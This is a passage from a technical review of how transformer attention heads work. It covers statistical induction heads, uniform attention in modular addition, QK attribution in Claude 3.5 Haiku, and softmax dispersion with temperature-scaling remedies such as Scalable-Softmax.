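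Statistical induction heads are a more useful case. An ordinary induction head copies what followed one earlier occurrence of the current token. If different tokens followed different occurrences, a good prediction should take all of them into account. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol's probability depended only on the previous symbol. These probabilities differed between sequences, so the model had to estimate them from the context.

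Take the sequence "a b a c a b a". The earlier occurrences of "a" were followed by "b", "c" and "b". The first layer works as in ordinary induction, but the second spreads its weight over all three successors:

| Method | Probability of a | of b | of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend only to the latest successor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over all successors | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Optimal estimate, if all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

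The optimal estimate adds 1 to each count before dividing, which matters less as the context gets longer. The trained models came close to optimal, and their attention patterns matched this construction by the end of training. Edelman and colleagues also found that the models learned in stages. The models first predicted every symbol with equal probability, then used each symbol's overall frequency in the context, and then switched rapidly to the frequencies of pairs. The second stage seems to have delayed the third, since models trained on sequences where overall frequencies were uninformative learned much faster.

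The usual induction test cannot distinguish a statistical induction head from one that picks a single match. The test uses a random sequence repeated twice, so nearly every token in the second copy has just one earlier occurrence, and both heads would put all their weight on the same token.

Large language models have heads that spread their attention in a similar way. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), Qwen and Gemma models counted between 2 and 10 relevant records hidden in a long text. The study computed the effective number of records that each head attended to and divided it by the actual number. The average was 81% for 32 heads in the Qwen model and 80% for six in the Gemma model, so with ten records a typical head effectively attended to about eight. The study chose these heads using a score that rewards broad coverage, so the averages are a poor guide to heads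 in general.

Spreading attention over the right tokens isn't enough for a correct count. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) compared a condition in which models failed to count a repeated word with one in which they succeeded. In all five models, the average attention entropy over the word list differed by at most 0.04 nats between the two conditions. Averaging over all layers could hide a change in a few important heads, but the result is evidence against the idea that attention collapses onto a few tokens when counting fails.

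### Modular addition with uniform attention

Uniform attention can also be a step in an exact calculation. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to do this with 59 in place of 12. Some had ordinary learned attention, while others had constant attention that always weighted both numbers equally. Both kinds reached full accuracy, and both usually arranged the numbers on circles.

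Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of attention lead to different algorithms. In one, which they call the Clock, the network adds the angles of the two numbers. Nanda and others had described this algorithm earlier. It requires multiplying parts of one number's vector by parts of the other's, which input-dependent attention makes possible.

The Pizza algorithm needs only the average. For numbers a and b on a circle where neighbouring numbers are an angle w apart, the midpoint is

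$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both equal 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 is in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 is in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the later layers only need to identify the line. They can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from the network's standard operations.

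The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, but both have their midpoint at the centre. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A network with constant attention was 32.8% accurate when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% accurate when they kept three. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs from each isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

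They then mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions and found that the dominant algorithm switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock once the share of learned attention passed a certain level.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They examined groups of neurons together instead of one at a time, across 703 trained models, and found that networks with uniform and learned attention both form the disc of midpoints that the Pizza algorithm uses. They found the same disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

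The later study provides direct evidence about internal representations, including those of an original example, so the claim that learned attention produces a different algorithm is now doubtful. The earlier measurements still show differences between the networks. With constant attention, the output responded almost identically to changes in either number's vector (99% similarity), but with learned attention the responses were much less similar (33%). Neither study gives reason to doubt that a network can add exactly with attention that never selects a token.

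### Work shared among several heads

Diffuse heads often contribute to a result that none of them computes alone. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not individual characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains.

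Several heads in the first two layers together estimate how many characters the current line contains so far. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then gradually spreads its attention over the tokens of the line. The weight left on the line break gives a rough estimate of how far into the line the current token is. Suppose a head stays on the line break for 5 tokens and can spread its attention over the next 10. With an average of 4 characters per token, full attention to the line break gives an estimate of about 20 characters, and no attention to it gives about 60. The head then corrects this estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

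Different heads cover different distances, and the model adds their outputs. The five main heads in the first layer together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues tested the mechanism by inserting "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes, into ordinary prose. Some of the heads then attended to both the "@@" and the previous line break, and the model became much less likely to break the line where it should. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the disruption correlated with how much attention a string drew away from the line break.

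Six broad heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small together form a summary of the preceding text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, separates each attention weight into a factor for position and a factor for content:

$$\alpha_i \approx \frac{p_i\, c_i}{\sum_j p_j\, c_j}$$

Here p_i is the weight that position i would get if all tokens were identical, and the content factor c_i depends on the token at that position. The denominator averages the content factors of many tokens, so it changes little between passages of the same kind. If the content factors vary independently with a standard deviation of half their mean, an even average over 400 tokens varies by 2.5%, while an average over 4 varies by 25%. When the denominator is nearly constant, each token's contribution depends almost entirely on the token and its position, and the output is the sum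 of these contributions.

Gibson used this to find neurons that respond to the general character of a text, working from the model's weights and the denominators measured on a single sample text. One neuron distinguishes British from American English. Words such as "favour", "Labour" and "whilst" raise its activation, while "favor", "mom" and "gotten" lower it. For the neurons found this way, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution of the six heads across 1,000 texts. These results come from one layer of an old model, and the test always used "the" as the current token, but they show that broad attention can have a simple explanation when several heads are combined.

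### Attention superposition

In both examples, a person can describe each head's role. Attention superposition, in which one behaviour is spread over several heads, would be harder to interpret because someone would see the behaviour only by considering those heads together.

A single head's attention pattern would then be misleading. For example, two heads could read the same feature from the tokens A, B and C, but the second could write it with the opposite sign.

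| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of head 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Weights of head 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Combined effect (head 1 minus head 2) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

Token B is the brightest in both attention maps but has no effect on the result. Together the heads compare A with C, which neither map shows.

The evidence for attention superposition in real models is mostly statistical. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a simplified replacement for an attention layer, in which each feature could travel through a combination of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce the layer equally well. The restricted features were also harder to interpret, and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence from preliminary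 work.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) say in *HeadVis* that they know of no confirmed example of a specific behaviour in superposition in a real language model. They say the line-breaking heads don't qualify because each is interpretable alone. A replacement layer might need extra features for reasons other than superposition, such as the limits of its own design.

The opposite problem, one head with several unrelated jobs, is better documented. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps measure line width but also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs fall into separate clusters for the three jobs. A researcher who had studied the head only on line breaks would have described correctly what it does there but missed its other two jobs.

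### QK attribution

None of the explanations so far gives a general account of why a head assigns a token a particular logit. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with QK attribution, which divides a logit into contributions from pairs of features. The method analyses the model without retraining it to have sharper or sparser attention.

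A feature in this sense is a direction in a token's vector that corresponds to something recognisable, such as "this is a first name". Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild each vector from a small number of directions out of a large set. If x is the vector of the token doing the attending and y the vector of the token it may attend to, then

$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i + b + e_x, \qquad y = \sum_j a'_j f_j + b + e_y$$

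Each f is a feature's direction, and each a or a′ is how strongly that feature is active. The vector b is a constant bias, and the two e terms are the autoencoder's reconstruction errors.

The logit is the dot product of the query made from x and the key made from y. Combining the query and key matrices into one, W = W_Qᵀ W_K, gives

$$z = x^\top W y = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a'_j\, f_i^\top W f_j + \text{terms with } b,\, e_x \text{ or } e_y$$

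Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one query feature and one key feature. The sum is exact, except that many models first apply a normalisation step, which has to be approximated as linear. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, W also depends on the distance between the tokens.

For the logit of 3 that "tea" received from the last word of "green tea and green", the terms might be as follows.

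| Query side | Key side | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Current token is "green" | Previous token was "green" | 2.4 |
| Current token is "green" | Token is a drink | 0.3 |
| Bias | Token is a noun | 0.5 |
| All other terms | | −0.2 |
| Total | | 3.0 |

The first row is the induction rule. The third is a general preference for nouns, whatever the current token. Fifty active features on each side would give 2,500 pairs, so researchers sort them by size and inspect the largest.

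### Head loadings and multitoken transcoders

A logit matters only if the head's output affects something, so Kamath and colleagues choose which heads to examine by starting from an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are active features and whose links show how strongly one feature influences another. Earlier versions of these graphs treated attention weights as fixed. They could show that information about "Sally" reached the end of a sentence, but not which head had moved it or why that head had attended to "Sally".

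A head loading is one head's share of such a link. For a source feature with strength a_s and direction v_s, and a target feature in the next layer with strength a_t and direction v_t, the loading of head h is

$$L_h = a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \alpha_h$$

V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices, and α_h is its attention weight from the target's token to the source's token. A head with a large attention weight has a small loading if its output doesn't point towards the target feature. The measure therefore avoids some of the errors that come from reading attention weights alone.

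The two features have to be in adjacent layers because the number of routes between them multiplies with every layer. With 32 heads per layer, there are 32,768 ways to pass through one head in each of three layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by finding features after every layer, so that each link passes through at most one head in sequence, although several heads can contribute to it in parallel. However, this makes the graph a less reliable guide to how the layers that process each token separately behave on prompts other than the one under study.

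Diffuse attention also causes problems for these graphs. In the comma-counting example, each of the 12 commas supplies only a twelfth of the head's output. A graph that keeps only the strongest links could drop all 12, even though together they determine the answer.

A multitoken transcoder is a more radical tool, because it replaces the attention layer with one made of features. This is the replacement that Jermyn and colleagues used in their superposition test. It works in three steps:

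- An encoder finds the active features at each token.
- Each feature moves between tokens according to its own attention pattern, a weighted combination of the patterns of the original heads. The weights of this combination also go by the name of head loadings, but training fixes them for each feature, whereas Kamath and colleagues compute theirs for each link in a particular prompt.
- A decoder converts the features that arrive at each token into the layer's output.

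Because the combination can have negative weights, a transcoder can represent the comparison of A and C in the example above as a single feature. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and found features of this kind, which attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Another feature attends to surprising tokens, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features mostly rely on heads already known to perform induction.

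A multitoken transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can show where information moves but not why. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the patterns from matched pairs of query and key features. They struggled to match the patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction.

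### Aunt Sally and multiple choice

The best evidence for QK attribution comes from case studies in which Kamath and colleagues changed the features that the method identified. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". At the second "Aunt", the heads that retrieve the name have high attention logits for "Sally" because their queries match names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by attending from it to the title before it.

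To test this, the researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only where the chosen heads use it to compute their logits, leaving it unchanged in the rest of the model. When they removed it completely, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

The intervention needed many heads, roughly 3–10% of those in the model. Kamath and colleagues suggest that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start to do so and make up for the loss. In support of this, they needed fewer than half as many heads when they prevented such compensation by freezing the attention patterns of all the others. Even then, the behaviour involves a group of heads, so any one head's attention map gives only part of the explanation.

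Multiple-choice questions are a harder case, because nearly all of the reasoning consists of choosing which option to attend to. Kamath and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it answered B. The heads that carry the answer respond to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. They tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening the feature on B and adding it to A or C moved the model's answer to that option. The researchers could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the parts of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct obscured the relevant inputs.

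Luger and colleagues later examined one of these heads on a broad range of text. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to attend to whatever content the model has marked as relevant to its upcoming output, which also helps in sentiment classification and two-speaker dialogue. The earlier description was accurate for the test prompt but too narrow to describe what the head does in general.

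Some answers depend on far fewer heads. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads respond to matches between the colour and the fruit, and others to mismatches. Changing the output of one such head reversed the answer.

### A head that matches rhymes

QK attribution can also reveal a rule that isn't apparent from the attended token. HeadVis, a tool from Anthropic, shows a head's attention across many texts and computes attributions for any pair of tokens. Luger and colleagues used it to find a "fuzzy" induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches sounds. In one poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before.

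The largest contribution to the logit comes from a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head copies a word, except that the match is approximate. The usual induction score would miss this behaviour because it only counts matches between identical tokens.

A head can attend sharply even to a token that seems irrelevant. Another head in the same model attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution showed that the "a" carried a feature for Zambia, which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. The head tends to attend from a place to something that does not belong with it, and when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

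### Competition inside softmax

QK attribution explains one token's attention logit at a time, but each attention weight depends on the logits of all the tokens. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They can compute attributions for every token's logit, including attributions that lower it, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter for how tokens compete for attention.

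The limit matters even for the largest contributions. If a pair of features adds 5 to the logit of every token, it appears at the top of every list and changes no weight at all, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. For a small change in the logits, the change in the weight of token j is

$$\mathrm{d}\alpha_j = \alpha_j\left(\mathrm{d}z_j - \sum_k \alpha_k\, \mathrm{d}z_k\right)$$

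A pair of features raises a token's attention weight only if it adds more to that token's logit than the attention-weighted average of what it adds across all tokens.

When attention is concentrated on one or two tokens, comparing their logits usually accounts for most of the competition. With diffuse attention, the average includes many tokens that each have little influence. Suppose a token has a logit of 5 and every other token has a logit of 2:

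| Number of other tokens | Logit of the first token | Its weight | Weight of each other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

QK attribution explains the first token's logit the same way in both rows, although the token's attention weight is almost fifty times smaller in the second. None of the thousand other tokens stands out as the cause of the drop. If some feature raised all their logits from 2 to 3, the first token's weight would fall further, to 0.007, but the attributions for its logit would not change.

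The counting head with a sink computes entirely through competition between tokens for attention. The start marker always has a logit of 0, so its attribution is the same whether the text has one comma or twelve, but its weight falls from 1/2 to 1/13, and that weight encodes the count. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could also follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A the higher logit. They studied only one pair of tokens at a time, so they would not have seen such a rule.

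Gibson's method avoids the problem for some diffuse heads by treating the softmax denominator as a constant. This works when a head's attention is broad and depends only weakly on what the tokens are. Some of the six GPT-2 heads attend more to very common words such as "the", so their denominators change when the proportion of those words is unusual. On a passage from the Bible, the approximation consistently underestimated what the heads contributed to a neuron that responds to religious text.

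## How temperature, logit size and sequence length set the sharpness of softmax

A softmax head can put most of its weight on one token only if that token's logit is far enough above the others, and the required gap grows with the number of tokens. The same head can therefore be sharp on a short text and diffuse on a long one. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion and prove that it eventually happens in every head of a standard transformer. How soon it happens depends on the temperature and on the head's logit spread, the difference between its largest and smallest logit on an input.

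### The dispersion bound

Suppose a head gives n tokens logits between m and M, so that its spread is δ = M − m. In the softmax formula, the numerator is at most e^(M/θ), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least e^(m/θ). No weight can therefore exceed

$$\alpha_k \le \frac{e^{M/\theta}}{n\,e^{m/\theta}} = \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

If the spread and the temperature stay fixed, this limit halves whenever the text doubles in length. On short texts the limit is above 1 and rules nothing out. The largest weight actually possible occurs when one token has the top logit and all the others tie at the bottom:

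$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{e^{\delta/\theta}}{e^{\delta/\theta} + n - 1}$$

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of every head in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The values in the last column come from the second formula at temperature 1.

| Model | Head | Logit spread | Most weight one token can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Smallest spread | 2.28 | 0.2% |
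| Gemma 2B | Average | 5.69 | 7% |
| Gemma 2B | Largest spread | 14.78 | 99.8% |
| Gemma 7B | Smallest spread | 0.09 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 7B | Average | 5.82 | 8% |
| Gemma 7B | Largest spread | 32.74 | over 99.99% |

A typical head in these models cannot select a single token from a file of this length, but some heads can. These figures also assume the best case. If the logits were spaced evenly between the lowest and the highest, the top token's weight would be about δ/n, which is 0.14% for the average Gemma 2B head and 0.37% for the one with the largest spread. A large spread is therefore necessary for sharp attention but not sufficient.

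Solving the second formula for δ gives the spread that a head needs to put 90% of its weight on one token at temperature 1:

| Tokens | Spread needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 |

Each tenfold increase in sequence length requires only 2.3 more logit spread to keep the same share of attention on one token. A head with a spread of 14.78 could keep 90% of its attention on one token in sequences of up to about 290,000 tokens. With the average spread of 5.69, a head could do so only up to about 34 tokens.

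Dispersion affects heads that select a fixed number of tokens, but not those that select a fixed proportion. If half the tokens match the query and their logits are 5.69 higher than those of the rest, the matching half gets 99.7% of the weight at any length. The averaging heads described in the previous section can therefore keep working on long texts, where a head that has to find one name fails.

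The weights stay unequal even as attention disperses. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that the normalised entropy of softmax attention approaches 1 as the text grows. But the ratio between the largest and smallest weight remains e^(δ/θ), where δ is the gap between the largest and smallest logit and θ is the temperature. For the average Gemma 2B head, this ratio is about 300. The effective number of tokens is at least n, the sequence length, divided by this ratio. For the same head, that minimum is 14 at 4,000 tokens and 338 at 100,000.

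### The theorem and its assumptions

Veličković and colleagues show that attention must disperse as the text grows in transformers that meet four conditions: the input tokens come from a finite vocabulary, every layer is a continuous function, every head applies softmax to the whole context, and the temperature is a fixed number above zero. For any threshold ε, there is a length beyond which every weight in every head is below ε. A model could avoid this if its logit spread kept growing with the text, but the four conditions prevent such growth.

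The proof starts from a finite set of input vectors, which fits into a bounded region. A continuous layer that processes tokens separately maps this region to another bounded one. An attention head outputs a weighted average, which stays inside the region that its values span. Queries and keys therefore have a maximum size that doesn't depend on the length of the text, and so do the logits. If the spread of the logits is at most δ, the bound puts every weight below ε for all n > e^(δ/θ)/ε.

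This length can be far beyond that of any real text. With a spread of 32.74, a head could keep 90% of its weight on one token in sequences of up to about 18 trillion tokens. The theorem proves that attention must eventually disperse, but determining whether this matters for a particular head requires measuring its spread.

*SEMA* (Tran, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to any normaliser that applies a continuous, positive function to each logit and divides by the total. Entmax falls outside this class because it can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, and it can resist dispersion. *SEMA* also shows why the theorem needs bounded logits. If token j has a logit of −2 ln j, its exponential is 1/j², and these exponentials never sum to more than π²/6, so the first token keeps more than 60% of the weight however long the text is.

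Some position encodings break the theorem's assumptions in the same way. ALiBi lowers each logit in proportion to the token's distance. With a penalty of 0.5 per token and otherwise equal logits, the nearest token always keeps at least 39% of the attention. A head restricted to a fixed window of recent tokens also avoids dispersion, as Tran and colleagues point out, because its softmax denominator stops growing. Neither method helps a head find one relevant token far back in the text.

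### Logit size and temperature in training

Multiplying every logit by 2 has the same effect on the weights as halving the temperature. A model can therefore learn sharper attention by enlarging its query and key matrices. Veličković and colleagues give the limit

$$\delta \le 2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\|y\|\,\max_i \|x_i\|$$

where σ_Q and σ_K are the largest factors by which the two matrices can lengthen a vector, y is the vector of the attending token, and the x_i are those of the tokens it can attend to. Transformers usually normalise the length of these vectors before attention, so the matrices have to supply most of the spread. In a small one-head model, the spread and the matrices grew together during training, even with a penalty on large parameters.

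Training does little to increase the spread of a head's logits beyond what the training texts require. When a head already has 99% of its weight on the right token, changing the logits hardly changes the weights, so the training signal almost vanishes. Noisy training data also discourages extreme parameters, and very large logits can make training unstable, as a later section explains. A head trained on short texts may therefore end up with a spread too small for long ones.

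A temperature of 1 is only a convention, since the query and key matrices can absorb any constant factor, but the choice can still affect how well a model trains. In *Continuum Attention* (2026), a new attention method beat softmax when both started at temperature 1, but softmax with a fixed temperature of 0.30 beat the new method at both context lengths, 192 and 512. A model could get the same result by learning a larger query matrix, so the advantage presumably comes from easier optimisation. *Learning to Focus* (2025) also sets or learns a lower temperature during training and reports significant gains on long-context tasks.

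### Finding the maximum of a growing list

Veličković and colleagues tested dispersion on a task that requires selecting only one item. Each item in a list has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes, and the model must name the class of the item with the highest priority. They trained a single attention head, with small networks before and after it, on lists of 5 to 16 items. They then tested it on longer lists, with ordinary softmax and with an adaptive temperature, explained in the next part.

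| Items in the list | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

Guessing would score 10%, so the head is almost useless at 16,384 items. Its attention weights were sharp on lists of the training size and spread out steadily as the lists grew.

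Dispersion may not explain the whole decline, because longer lists also make the task harder. The average gap between the two highest priorities is about 0.06 with 16 items and 0.00006 with 16,384. Even a head that picked exactly one item would need to distinguish these near-ties. A test with a fixed gap between the highest priority and the rest would better isolate the effect of length.

Gemma 2B showed a related pattern when Veličković and colleagues asked it for the maximum of a list. The entropy of its first-layer attention heads rose as the list grew. This is weaker evidence, because raw entropy also rises with length in a head that was diffuse from the start.

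### Why zero temperature doesn't fix a trained model

The theorem requires a temperature above zero, so setting it to zero would prevent dispersion. Veličković and colleagues argue that doing so lowers a trained model's accuracy because the highest logit is sometimes on the wrong token. Zero temperature then removes the right token from the average, whereas at a positive temperature it still contributes and later layers may recover the answer from it.

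Suppose the right token has a logit of 5.5, one wrong token has 6, and all others have 0. The right token's weight then depends on the temperature as follows:

| Temperature | Weight with 16 tokens | Weight with 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature suppresses the many irrelevant tokens, but it also favours the wrong token over the right one. The temperature that best balances these effects falls as the text gets longer, from about 1.2 with 16 tokens to 0.65 with 1,000, but stays above zero.

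Zero temperature would do even more damage to averaging heads, such as the one that counts commas. Tiny differences between their logits are harmless at temperature 1, but at zero temperature they give one arbitrary token all the weight.

### Adaptive temperature

Veličković and colleagues' remedy is to lower the temperature only when a head's attention is spread out. The method computes the weights at temperature 1, measures their entropy H, and computes the weights again at a new temperature:

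$$\theta = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1}{-1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4}\right) \quad \text{for } H > 0.5$$

The temperature stays at 1 when the entropy is below 0.5. It is 0.79 at an entropy of 1, and between 0.41 and 0.48 at entropies from 2 to 5. The researchers derived this curve from examples of the list task in which the highest item did not have the highest logit. For each example, they searched for the temperature that gave the highest item the most weight, then fitted a polynomial to the results.

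The gains on the list task are statistically significant for lists of 64 items or more, but they are at most four percentage points. They may be small partly because the polynomial, with its published coefficients, stops lowering the temperature above an entropy of about 5.9, or 380 effective tokens, so it doesn't sharpen the most diffuse heads. The method also multiplies the logit spread by at most about 2.4, which delays dispersion but doesn't prevent it.

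A larger test used CLRS-Text, a benchmark in which language models carry out thirty classic algorithms, such as sorting, on text inputs. Applying the formula to an already trained Gemma 2B did not work well. Numbers in this benchmark often span several tokens, so a head often needs to attend to more than one token to read a number. When Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned the model with adaptive temperature in every head, it outperformed a normally fine-tuned model on nearly all the algorithms. The exceptions included Heapsort and bubble sort, whose inputs fill much of the context and are longer than those used to fit the polynomial. Heads in a large model therefore seem to need training to use the new temperature.

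### Multiplying logits by the logarithm of the length

The logit spread a head needs grows with ln n, so a simpler remedy is to multiply the logits by ln n. Chiang and Cholak (2022) introduced this in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* for FIRST, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s starts with a 1.

In their analysis, a head gives the first symbol a logit of c and every other symbol a logit of 0, so softmax gives the first symbol e^c times the weight of each of the n − 1 others. If the others all disagree with the first, the answer is right only when c > ln(n − 1). With c = 3, the first symbol has about 20 times the weight of each other symbol, so 21 opposing symbols outweigh it. Multiplying the logits by ln n changes the ratio to n^c, so with c = 1 the first symbol outweighs all the others combined at any sequence length.

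Trained transformers behaved as this analysis suggests. Models trained on strings of 10 to 300 symbols made errors on strings of 1,000, and those trained on strings of 10 did barely better than guessing. All of them reached perfect accuracy with ln n scaling.

The effect on translation from English to Vietnamese was smaller. When Chiang and Cholak trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, scaling raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 11.4 to 12.4. When training and test sentences had the same range of lengths, scaling made no significant difference (32.6 without it and 32.5 with it).

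Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, lets each head learn how strongly to scale:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{(s\ln n)\,z_i}}{\sum_j e^{(s\ln n)\,z_j}} = \frac{n^{s z_i}}{\sum_j n^{s z_j}}$$

Here s is a learned number for each head. The temperature is in effect 1/(s ln n), which falls as the text gets longer, so the dispersion theorem no longer applies. If the top logit is more than 1/s above the second, the top token's weight approaches 1 as n grows. If all logits lie within 1/s of each other, every weight still approaches zero. The same head can therefore select one token or average over many, depending on the gaps between its logits.

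In Nakanishi's example, one token has a logit of 3, all others have −2, and s is 0.43:

| Tokens | Top weight with softmax | Top weight with Scalable-Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.9996 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | above 0.9999 |

Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested them on retrieving a seven-digit number hidden in a longer text. The Scalable-Softmax model retrieved it fairly reliably at about ten times the training length, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. At 8,000 tokens, even the standard model's best head gave the number almost no attention weight. Across 100 trials, retrieval tended to succeed when some head gave the number a large weight.

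The comparison probably overstates the effect of dispersion. To handle the longer texts, Nakanishi changed a constant in the position encoding by a factor of 50 without further training, which harmed the standard model even on short texts. However, *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) also reports that Scalable-Softmax improved retrieval in long texts, with almost all the position encodings it compared.

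Scalable-Softmax improved retrieval most when the model trained with it from the start. When Nakanishi swapped it in for softmax after training, predictions on short texts got worse and retrieval improved only partly. Switching for the last eighth of training brought overall prediction close to that of a model trained with Scalable-Softmax throughout, but retrieval remained far behind. Heads apparently learn queries and keys that suit the temperature they train with.

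### How fast the temperature should fall

Nakanishi let a model learn a separate multiplier for each context length, and chose ln n because the learned values followed a roughly logarithmic curve. Other researchers have proposed the square root of ln n or the square of ln n. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right rate depends on how many tokens score close to the top one.

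Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose logits are within t of the highest, including the top token itself. The critical multiplier for the logits is

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

If the multiplier grows much more slowly than Λ as the text gets longer, the weights of the top two tokens become indistinguishable. If it grows much faster, the entropy goes to zero. For 999 competitors at a distance of 3, Λ is ln(1,000)/3 = 2.3. Moving nine of them to a distance of 0.5 raises Λ to ln(10)/0.5 = 4.6. A few close competitors can therefore require a lower temperature than a thousand distant ones.

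If the gap between the highest logit and its competitors stays fixed as the sequence length n grows, the multiplier on the logits must grow in proportion to ln n to keep attention sharp. If the logits follow a normal distribution, the highest one moves further from the rest as n increases, so growth in proportion to the square root of ln n is enough. If the competitors move closer to the highest logit, the multiplier has to grow faster than ln n.

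Hayase and Karakida tested this by raising ln n to different powers. For Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens, the best power was 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2.0 at 32,768. Estimates from the logits alone were 2.3 and about 1.75. A model the size of GPT-2 small, trained from scratch with a free multiplier at each position, learned powers of 0.35 to 0.46, and the estimates from its logits were 0.52 to 0.69. The estimates are higher for Qwen than for the smaller model, as the measured powers are, although those for Qwen come from only nine documents.

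The GPT-2 result does not directly contradict Nakanishi's curve, which has an added constant that Hayase and Karakida left out. Between 64 and 1,024 tokens, ln n rises only from 4.2 to 6.9, so such curves are hard to tell apart over this range. Vasylenko and colleagues also found that separate heads of one model learn clearly different curves, which is a reason to doubt that one rule suits every head.

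### What released models do

Several open models from 2025 and 2026 lower the temperature on long texts. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scales the temperature at inference and has some layers without position encodings, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). *Ministral 3* (2026) describes Mistral models that use YaRN and a position-dependent temperature to extend their context from 16,384 to 262,144 tokens.

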